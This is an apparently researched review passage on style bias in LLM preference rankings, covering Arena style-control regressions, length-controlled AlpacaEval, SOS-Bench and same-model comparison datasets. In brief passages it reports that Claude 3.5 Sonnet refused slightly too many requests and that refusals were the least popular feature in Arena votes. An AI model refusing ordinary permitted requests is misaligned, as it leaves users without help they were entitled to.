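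The main problem is that users choose whether to continue. Someone who asks for a synonym votes and leaves, while someone debugging a program may stay for ten exchanges. Zilinskas and colleagues let the formatting coefficients vary by subject and found nearly the same contrast, but people with different goals can ask about the same subject. A user might also continue because they couldn't choose between the first pair of answers, and a vote after one exchange may still be careful.

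Part of the contrast could also arise because the study counts formatting across everything the models wrote before the vote. Ten extra bold phrases stand out more between two single answers than between two long conversations, but the regression treats both differences as equal. That would weaken the bold coefficient in longer conversations even if voters' tastes were the same. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since length is also counted across the whole conversation and its coefficient fell much less.

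If the cue hypothesis is right, adding bold text at random to otherwise identical answers should change more votes after one exchange than after several, but testing this would require more than the existing votes.

### Tone, emoji and waiting time

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone as features in Arena's style-control regression. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

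In the raw votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages don't control for which model wrote each reply, so they include any other advantages of the cheerful models. The regression controls for model, length and formatting. Its coefficients were 0.029 for very positive replies, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The order is the same as in the raw votes, but the coefficients are small compared with 0.238 for length. When length and formatting were left out of the regression, the coefficient for very positive replies rose to 0.042 and the one for neutral replies fell to −0.046, so the tone coefficients then included some of the effect of length and formatting. The number of emoji had almost no effect (−0.004).

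Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and prefer the model that complies. In those cases the user requested harshness, so it is part of the response's quality rather than its style.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat application, where users occasionally see their current model's next reply beside one from another model, with both names hidden. Replies 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI's regression includes the differences in length, formatting and loading time, and a term for the model the user was already talking to. Longer, more formatted and slower replies did better.

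Scale AI's regression gives waiting time a positive coefficient. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that an unmeasured confounder could be responsible. Because the regression includes model terms, such a confounder would have to vary between replies from the same model. For example, a model might take longer over a hard question and produce a better answer as a result. Either way, the coefficient is not evidence that users like to wait. The coefficient for length comes from the same regression and should be interpreted with the same caution.

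Scale AI's data also include capable models that often wrote without formatting, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These models tended to rank lower than they otherwise might have. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth, but it returned to ninth when the adjustment also included length and loading time. Such models help researchers separate the effect of style from that of capability.

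### Comparing coefficients between arenas

Two smaller studies use relative differences, as LMSYS does. *MedArena* analyses 1,571 preferences from clinicians, who spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair. Huang and colleagues asked ten AI systems to train chatbots from the same base model, then had visitors to a conference and a website compare the chatbots. The systems received the votes on their own chatbots and trained those chatbots further before a second round of voting. The style regressions use 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second.

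| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chen and colleagues on sentiment, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| *MedArena* | 0.118* | −0.399 | 0.085* | 0.631 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169* | 0.294 | −0.007* | 0.223 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117* | −0.007* |

An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval includes zero. (The first two rows have no published intervals here, but they rest on far more votes.)

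Even these numbers are only roughly comparable, because each study standardises the differences over its own votes. Suppose voters in two arenas react identically to length, with a coefficient of 1 for each unit of relative difference. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.2 in one arena and 0.4 in the other, the reported coefficients will be 0.2 and 0.4. The second arena's voters would look twice as fond of long answers only because its models varied more in length. Length varied widely in Huang and colleagues' first round, where one chatbot's median answer was 61 tokens and another's was 519.

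The French results cannot go in the table because their coefficients are not numerically comparable with LMSYS's, as Zilinskas and colleagues warn. They standardise the plain difference in each feature (Scale AI also uses plain differences), so twelve headers against none is a much larger gap than one header against none. In LMSYS's version, the two gaps are equal. The lower length coefficient in France (+8.3%, against 28% at Chatbot Arena) is therefore not evidence that French users care less about length. The French regression also contains nine features that LMSYS's lacks, and several of them overlap with length.

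The responses clinicians preferred in *MedArena* had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but the length coefficient was not significant once the regression included model scores and formatting. *MedArena* concludes that length contributes little to perceived quality. However, the coefficient's interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, so the data are compatible with both no effect and Chatbot Arena's coefficient of 0.249. Clinicians explained about a tenth of their votes, and roughly a third of those explanations mentioned depth and detail. Adding detail makes a response longer, so a length term would pick up some of this preference.

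The large positive coefficient for bold text and the negative one for lists may partly result from how the study counted these features. It counts every asterisk followed by a space as a list item, and bold text is marked with two asterisks at each end of a phrase. If the count was literal, many bold phrases also registered as list items. The effects of two features that overlap so much are hard to separate, and often one estimate comes out too high and the other too low. For a response with one standard deviation more of both, the coefficients sum to 0.232, or 26% higher odds, which is less surprising than either coefficient alone.

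Between the two rounds run by Huang and colleagues, the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007, while the one for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. The intervals overlap in both cases, so the differences could reflect the small samples rather than a change in voters' tastes.

One chatbot from that study also shows the limits of adjusting for length. In the first round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained a model that gave very short answers. That model came last even with style control, 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot built from the same base. After further training, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the adjusted gap shrank to 35 points. If only length had changed, and style control had removed its whole effect, the adjusted gap would have stayed the same. Perhaps the longer answers contained things that users needed, or perhaps a linear adjustment is too weak for answers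 as short as 61 tokens. The further training may also have improved the model in other ways. Longer answers were not the only way to get a better score, since another chatbot gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before.

Arena has since used the same technique to control for two biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site added a term for each bias to its regression in May 2026.

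If the site assigns sides at random, the position coefficient is easier to interpret than any style coefficient. Good answers are equally likely to appear on either side, so an advantage for the left must come from the position itself. The coefficient for a shared company is harder to interpret, much like the style coefficients. A user may have been talking to that company's model because she already liked its answers, and the new model may resemble it in both style and capability.

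## What a style-adjusted ranking measures

A style-adjusted ranking predicts how models would rank if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. Zilinskas and colleagues observed that switching on style control on compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Voters may have overrated models whose answers had an attractive layout, so the adjustment removed a bias. But the layout may also have been part of what made those answers good, in which case the adjustment removed credit for some of their quality.

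### The case for each explanation

LMSYS presented style control as a way to separate the effect of writing style from that of content, and GPT-4o mini is a good example of why this is useful. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* observes that people would not expect this small model to be near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. The model had a distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks. A developer can make a model write more lists by adding one line to its prompt, but this doesn't change the model's abilities, so it shouldn't change a ranking of ability.

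The same post also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. Refusals tend to be short and plain, so a regression with no term for them attributes part of Claude's losses to brevity and raises its score in the adjusted ranking. Users who wanted help would probably say that Claude deserved to lose those votes.

The quality explanation is most convincing for length, because longer answers usually contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the information in answers by their conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who has seen the instruction. Longer answers had higher conditional entropy, and the paper concludes that this is the main way in which length raises a model's win rate. If so, adjusting for length penalises models for giving users more information. But unpredictable text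 isn't necessarily useful. An irrelevant anecdote or an unexpected false claim would also raise the measure. By design, it doesn't account for whether the content is desirable, so it cannot distinguish a fuller answer from a padded one.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an automated judge in place of voters. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. LMSYS later adapted this method for style control.

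They fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ are

$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' scores. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three counts as just under 1. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty matter more for some models than for others.

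Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model's long answers add 0.6 to its log-odds of winning and the other terms sum to −0.4 on every instruction. The model would win 55% of its comparisons but have a length-controlled win rate of 40%.

Each model has its own length coefficient, $\phi_m$, whereas arenas estimate one for all models. The coefficient comes from how the model's answers fared when they were longer or shorter relative to the baseline's, so a constant advantage in capability does not affect it. However, a model may write longer answers on subjects it knows better, and the coefficient then includes the benefit of that knowledge. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator, assuming without testing that its effect is a bias.

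"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also shows how the adjustment can reward bad answers. It cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The raw rate was fairer, since an answer of a few characters is rarely useful. Claude's refusals raise the same problem in a milder form.

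### The test with verbose prompts

Dubois and colleagues then asked several models to "Answer with as much detail as possible", or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The table shows the win rates as percentages.

| Model | Win rate | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
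| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

On the raw score, Claude 2.1 could overtake the June 2023 version of GPT-4 just by writing longer answers. The adjustment made such gains much smaller. Across the models, the normalised standard deviation of the win rate over the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

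It is less clear that the win rate should stay the same. The verbose prompt changed the content of the answers as well as their style, because it added detail, and more detail may make an answer better. Some of the longer answers might therefore also have scored higher on an ideal measure of quality.

Some dependence on length remains after the adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to write to a requested length. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on that length. The variation could be length bias that the regression did not remove, or the model may have written better answers at some lengths than at others.

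The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The evidence for a real improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07).

Even if the improvement were certain, it would not be evidence about capability, because Chatbot Arena is itself a preference ranking, and two preference rankings can agree perfectly because both reward the same style. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and note that its users may attend to surface features more than to factuality. They used the raw Arena ranking, since style control did not yet exist, and Arena's voters also tended to choose longer answers. The higher correlation suggests that the judge had rewarded length differently from human voters and that the adjustment reduced the difference.

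### Rankings against benchmarks without votes

Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA's rankings with benchmarks that involve no arena votes. They used three rankings of the same 116 models: the raw ranking, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for all thirteen style features.

Adjusting for formatting left the ratings similar overall, but some models moved far. Mistral Small 2603 fell from ninth place to 33rd, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily and fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which rose 43. These ranks are not comparable with those on the live leaderboard, which uses different votes.

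The table gives the rank correlation of each ranking with seven measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, and the other six test narrower skills such as science, mathematics and programming.

| Measure | Models matched | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Everything adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
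| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. The seven results are also not independent, because each comparison uses the same compar:IA rankings and many of the same models. On the Epoch index, the interval runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. The full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations, again with intervals that include zero.

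At most 38 of the 116 models had a match. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 was matched to the Epoch index, so the test cannot show whether their moves, the two most striking on the live leaderboard, were corrections. Among the models that the index does cover, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. Style control on the live leaderboard nevertheless widened the weaker model's lead from ten places to 15, moving Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to 12th and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th.

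Better coverage would still not settle the dispute, because a purely cosmetic bias can make a ranking agree more closely with capability. Suppose that ratings depend equally on capability and friendliness, and that the two are uncorrelated. Ratings then have a correlation of 0.71 with capability. Now suppose that voters also like bold text, equally strongly and only for its looks, and that its use has a correlation of 0.6 with capability and none with friendliness. The correlation between ratings and capability rises to 0.78. An adjustment that correctly removed the bias would lower it back to 0.71.

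The opposite can happen too. Most of these benchmarks score only whether the final answer is right, not how clearly the model explains it. If clear layout helps users but has little to do with mathematical skill, adjusting for layout could raise the correlation with a mathematics benchmark while removing something users value.

Agreement with Arena, by contrast, rose slightly after the adjustment for formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA's rankings with four of Arena's, the raw and style-controlled rankings for all votes and for French votes. All four correlations increased, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 with the raw ranking for all votes, but the intervals for these changes also include zero. If both patterns are real, the adjustment made compar:IA a better predictor of another arena's votes and a worse predictor of benchmark scores.

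### Three checks on the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues also looked for signs of bias or quality in the votes. The correlation between a model's rating and its average formatting is 0.60, and it falls to 0.46 with style-adjusted ratings. The adjustment might have removed the correlation if formatting were only a cosmetic advantage, but strong models could also format more for unrelated reasons. The ratings are not an independent measure of quality because they come from the same votes as the style coefficients.

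They then divided the models into three tiers by raw rating and estimated the formatting coefficients separately for each tier. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning in the bottom tier, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% at the top. The same increase in lists was associated with 13.8% higher odds in the bottom tier, 8.8% higher in the middle and 5.4% lower at the top. Perhaps voters rely more on layout when neither answer is very good. But weak models may also vary more in whether they produce a complete, organised answer, which would give the same pattern.

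In the last check, a model's average formatting had a correlation of −0.98 with the change in its rating. Models that format heavily almost always lose points, and plain ones gain them. The regression should produce this pattern whenever its formatting coefficients are positive, whether voters liked how the answers looked or found them easier to use.

The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings predicted different winners in 7,273 of 137,113 votes, or 5.3%. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

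### A later test with ten chatbots

In a newer comparison, from October 2026, Huang and colleagues measured how far each of their ten chatbots had progressed from the shared base model towards NVIDIA's own chatbot on twelve capability benchmarks. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. That difference is too small to be informative with only ten models, but there is no sign that the adjustment helped.

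Adjusting for style only slightly reduced the rank correlation between a chatbot's median answer length and its rating, from 0.78 to 0.72. Chatbots that wrote longer answers may really have been better, or the adjustment may have been too weak.

The top of the ranking is more informative. The best of the ten, trained by GPT-6 Astra, had closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's chatbot on the benchmarks. Voters gave NVIDIA's chatbot the higher raw rating, 1,182 to 1,161, matching the benchmark order. Style control removed that lead, leaving them at 1,094 and 1,095. A 21-point lead is small, and this is only one pair, but here the adjustment moved the ranking away from measured capability.

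The benchmarks that correlated best with the human ratings were largely preference tests. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard, which both use an automated judge to rate chat answers. For two mathematics competitions, it was 0.10 and −0.30.

### SOS-Bench

If preference scores mostly measured capability, training that raised them should also raise scores on tests with known answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) built SOS-Bench to check this. It combines 152,380 test items from 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. They compared its results with those from Arena-Hard-Auto, an earlier version of Arena-Hard in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's.

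The table shows scores for three models based on Llama 3 8B before and after DPO training on UltraFeedback preferences. Each model had already been trained on a different set of example conversations.

| First training set | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
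| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the models and rose by half for the third, while world knowledge fell each time. Apart from safety in the Magpie model, the gains on the objective tests were small. This is good evidence that preference training can raise a judge's score without raising world knowledge. It is weaker evidence that style caused the increase, because the new answers may have been more complete or better suited to open-ended requests, improvements that multiple-choice questions would not measure.

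Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with the objective measures, but their comparison of eight leading models supports only the milder claim that the correlation is weaker than with Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation was 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The last two are collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, any correlation below about 0.7 could be due to chance.

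They also asked judges to grade answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation across models between the style grade and the overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These figures don't establish a style bias, because the grades for correctness, completeness and style overlap heavily. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, these three grades depended about equally on one common factor, which had little to do with safety or conciseness. If a judge gave good answers higher grades for all three, each grade would correlate highly with the overall score, even if style had no special influence on the verdict. They also used an unusual definition of style, which covered varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and they told judges to mark down unnecessary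 lists.

The researchers' most direct evidence comes from altering one model's answers and having GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Having the answers rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, lowered it by 96%. The two changes differ greatly in size, since one wrong sentence in a page of advice is much easier to miss than constant jeering. A concise rewrite lowered the score by 63%, but it also removed tips and commentary that some users would have wanted. Differences in capability cannot explain any of these drops, because every version began as an answer from the same model.

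## Comparisons that keep the model fixed

A developer can remove differences in capability from a comparison by taking both responses from one model. The two samples in such a *same-model pair* answer the same prompt but differ because language models generate text partly at random. Both sides have the same average capability and the same house style, meaning the model's usual length, layout and tone.

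This does more than giving each model a score in a regression. Write the quality of a response as the model's average quality on that prompt, $a(x)$, plus the response's own departure from that average, $u$. For models A and B, the difference in quality is

$$a_A(x) - a_B(x) + u_A - u_B.$$

An arena regression replaces $a_A(x) - a_B(x)$ with a single gap for all prompts, although models are better at some subjects than at others. When both responses come from the same model, the two averages cancel on every prompt, leaving only the difference between the responses' departures from that model's average.

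That difference can still mislead. A model might bold its result after working through a sum but write plain prose when it guesses, so an analyst has to check the quality of each response.

### Why similar samples are expensive

Same-model pairs give little information about style when the model has a consistent house style, because few pairs differ in style. If a model uses bold text in 95% of its responses, only 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) have bold text in exactly one response. Then 2,000 votes include about 190 useful comparisons, and the margin of error on bold text's share of wins is about seven percentage points. With the two models from the earlier example, which used bold text in 80% and 20% of their responses, 2,000 votes would include 1,360 useful comparisons, and the margin would be under three points. That estimate is more precise, but it also includes the effect of the difference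 in capability.

Responses from a single model also tend to cover a narrow range of styles. If a model always writes between 300 and 400 words, comparing its responses can show whether people prefer the longer end of that range, but not whether they would prefer 100 words or 1,000.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that repeated samples from the same model vary little, though they measured values rather than style. They gave 21 models everyday prompts and checked whether each set of four samples from a model included a response that leaned towards traditional values. On average, only 15% did. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, did not reliably increase that share. Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised it to 60%.

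Someone studying style could similarly ask one model for a plain answer and a heavily formatted one. The two answers would differ much more in style, but the instruction might also change the content.

### Community Alignment and PRISM

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four responses, then continued the conversation for up to three more turns. The median participant completed 26 conversations, enough to study individual tastes. For 44% of the comparisons, participants also explained their choice.

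The same model wrote all four responses, so capability is equal. In the first turn, however, it wrote three of them under an instruction to be diverse and the fourth, its default answer, without that instruction. A default answer may be more direct than one written to express a particular set of values, and it may have a different layout, so the difference in instructions is a possible confounder. First turns make up about 39% of all turns in the English-language subset that Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*

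PRISM, an older dataset with about 1,400 participants, uses both designs. In the first turn, a participant usually sees four responses from different models, out of a pool of 21. In later turns, both responses come from the model the participant preferred in the first turn. Roughly 19,000 of PRISM's 57,900 preference pairs are same-model pairs. Because the first-turn responses come from different models, a reward model can easily learn to predict preferences from which model wrote a response. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on this shortcut.

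PRISM looks like a good dataset for testing how much of a style preference is due to differences between models, since the same people judged both kinds of pair. An analyst could estimate the formatting coefficient in the first turn and again in later turns. A lower coefficient in later turns would be ambiguous, however, because Zilinskas and colleagues found that formatting had a weaker association with winning in longer conversations on the French arena, even though the two models stayed different throughout.

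PRISM's participants also chose their own model for the later turns. Someone who likes lists may have picked a model that writes many of them, and would then see few pairs in which only one response has a list. This makes the sample less representative, but it can't create a false preference within a pair, because the same model wrote both responses. The responses are also too short for much formatting. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of votes between related models, reports that those in the first turn are only about 50 words long.

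### What predicts choices in each kind of data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets, including these two and Arena, for features that predict people's choices, without choosing the features in advance. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature based on five pairs in which that feature was strong. A second model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept the description only if the results matched the feature's values more than chance would explain.

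The autoencoder was trained without the votes, so its features show how the responses in a dataset differ, regardless of which ones people preferred. In PRISM, many features concern whether the model engages with the question, gives opinions or mentions being an AI. In Community Alignment, they mostly concern subject matter and values, such as sustainability or luxury. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the responses were sampled. PRISM's came from 21 models and vary more in style, tone and refusals, while Community Alignment's came from prompting one model and vary more in topic, with a fairly consistent style.

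They then estimated how each feature related to the votes, adjusting for length. The table shows the features closest to formatting. The last column compares a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival with its predicted win rate when it has less.

| Dataset | Authors of the responses | Feature | Pairs in which it differs | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
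| Arena | Many models | Headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | One model | Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48 points |
| Community Alignment | One model | Prose without an outline or letter template | 10% | −35 points |
| PRISM | 21 models, then one | A single general answer without lists or steps | 16% | +5 points |

A difference of 19 points means the formatted response wins about 60% of the time at equal length, while a difference of −48 points means the prose response wins only about 26% of the time.

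One model wrote every answer in Community Alignment, yet formatting predicts choices there better than any other feature in the dataset, so formatted answers don't win only because stronger models write them. Movva and colleagues had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so neater layout of correct calculations than of wrong ones is unlikely to explain the result.

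Keeping the model fixed doesn't remove every difference in quality. After the prose feature, the strongest predictor is whether a response gives concrete, practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or social critique (+36 points). One participant asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggested a classic tuxedo, and the losing one began by arguing that sustainability should come first. Participants had good reason to reject the losing response, whatever its layout. If responses that digress like this are also more often in prose, prose will lose more often for reasons unrelated to format.

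That is unlikely to account for everything, because the ten strongest features in Community Alignment all remained significant when Movva and colleagues put them in one regression. But the regression can only adjust for features the autoencoder found, and none of those identifies the default answer.

Some participants also found lists more useful. One person, choosing among suggestions for a bike tour, said the list made the route easier to read and understand. Another chose the most structured response because the user had asked for a plot outline, so structure was part of the request.

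The best evidence of taste in this dataset is that people disagreed. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary from person to person, and the effect of using prose instead of lists varied nearly twice as much as any other. They estimate that 18% of participants prefer paragraphs. This preference also varied with age, gender and education. A model's capability can't explain why one person consistently picks its lists and another its paragraphs. But people may have different needs, so a paragraph could be the better answer for some of them.

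### One feature, followed across datasets

The features in the table differ, so their values are only loosely comparable. Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same list of features, including a "long, heavily structured response with headings, lists, and stylistic formatting". This allows a comparison of one style feature between single-model and mixed-model data, but the datasets also differ in their participants, prompts and instructions. Someone who asks Arena to write code may want a different layout from someone whom researchers have asked to discuss religion, whichever models answer them.

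A better test would vary only whether the two responses come from the same model. The MultiPref dataset, which Bakshi and colleagues describe, comes close. It pairs six models in all 21 possible combinations, including each model with itself, with about 500 comparisons per combination. Two crowd workers and two experts rated every comparison. An analyst could estimate one formatting coefficient from the roughly 3,000 same-model comparisons and another from the roughly 7,500 comparisons between different models. Both sets have the same kinds of prompts and raters. If the coefficient were much lower in the same-model comparisons, differences between models would be the likely reason.

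### Tests with a right and a wrong answer

Same-model pairs can also test whether an automated judge or reward model recognises quality when style offers little help. Two benchmarks from 2024, JudgeBench and the correctness tests in Preference Proxy Evaluations, sample one model repeatedly on questions with checkable answers and compare its correct responses with its incorrect ones. Favouring the house style of strong models does not raise a judge's score, because both responses have that style.

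The design leaves out questions that the model always or never solves, because it needs both correct and incorrect responses to the same question. Style can also still correlate with correctness. A model may write longer responses when it is more likely to be wrong, and a judge that prefers short responses would then appear to be good at judging mathematics. And because one response in each pair is always better, a high score shows that the judge can detect errors, but not how much style affects its choices. Measuring that requires pairs that are equally correct and differ in presentation.

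### Two versions of one base model

Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of text and then tune it to act as an assistant. Two assistants tuned from the same base model share most of their knowledge, but their styles can differ much more than those of two responses sampled from one model.

In an early example from 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had weaker models imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers liked the imitating models' responses, but their ratings were a poor guide to factual knowledge. The workers may still have been rewarding more than style, because a model that has learned to answer the question it was asked is more useful, even if it knows no more facts.

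The same experiment also shows that models with the same base can differ in capability, since training on answers to benchmark-like questions did make the models more accurate. Tuning a model for conversation may also make it better or worse at particular tasks.

Style control narrowed the thirty-place gap in rank between Meta's experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick and the released version by only three places. Style control at the time had no term for tone, so other features of style, such as the experimental version's enthusiasm, may account for many more of those places.

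The two versions may also have differed in which requests they answered. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request was the least popular feature in Arena's votes (−31 points), and that voters often preferred a response with unsafe content to a refusal. They reversed 1,000 votes in which this pattern was strongest and recalculated the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. The Llama model's label in their chart includes the number 03, so it is probably the experimental version, which carried a March date. If so, part of its popularity came from complying with requests that other models refused. Adjusting for length and formatting doesn't remove this effect, because compliance is not a matter of style. The recalculation doesn't show whether the released version refused more often.

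### Votes between close relatives

A Bradley-Terry score comes from a model's results against all its opponents, so it implies how often the model should beat its own predecessor. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, $k$, to the usual equation:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B).$$

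For unrelated models, $k$ is 1. A higher value means that votes are more one-sided than the gap in scores predicts.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 44% |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 43% |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | – |
| Unrelated models | 1 | – | 35% |

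With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. In one case, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

Bakshi and colleagues offer an explanation from choice theory. Suppose a response's appeal to a voter is the model's score plus a random part, with variance $\sigma^2$, for everything particular to that voter and prompt. If the random parts for two models have correlation $\rho$, the difference in appeal has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Two versions of one model probably please and annoy the same people on the same prompts, so much of the random part cancels and a small real advantage decides more of the votes. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a variance about 53% as large as for unrelated models ($1/1.37^2$).

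The main analysis drops ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side instead lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multiplier was 1.24, with an interval that included 1. The pattern for sizes and for models from one company was similar in both years, though again less certain in the later data.

Votes were more decisive when the answers were similar in style. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar answers were in wording, meaning and style. Their measure of style combined length with counts of headings, lists, bold text and other formatting. In the 2025 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the multiplier by 12% for wording, 9% for style and 7% for meaning. In a 2024 sample that included the answers, style similarity was the best single predictor, and lists contributed most to it.

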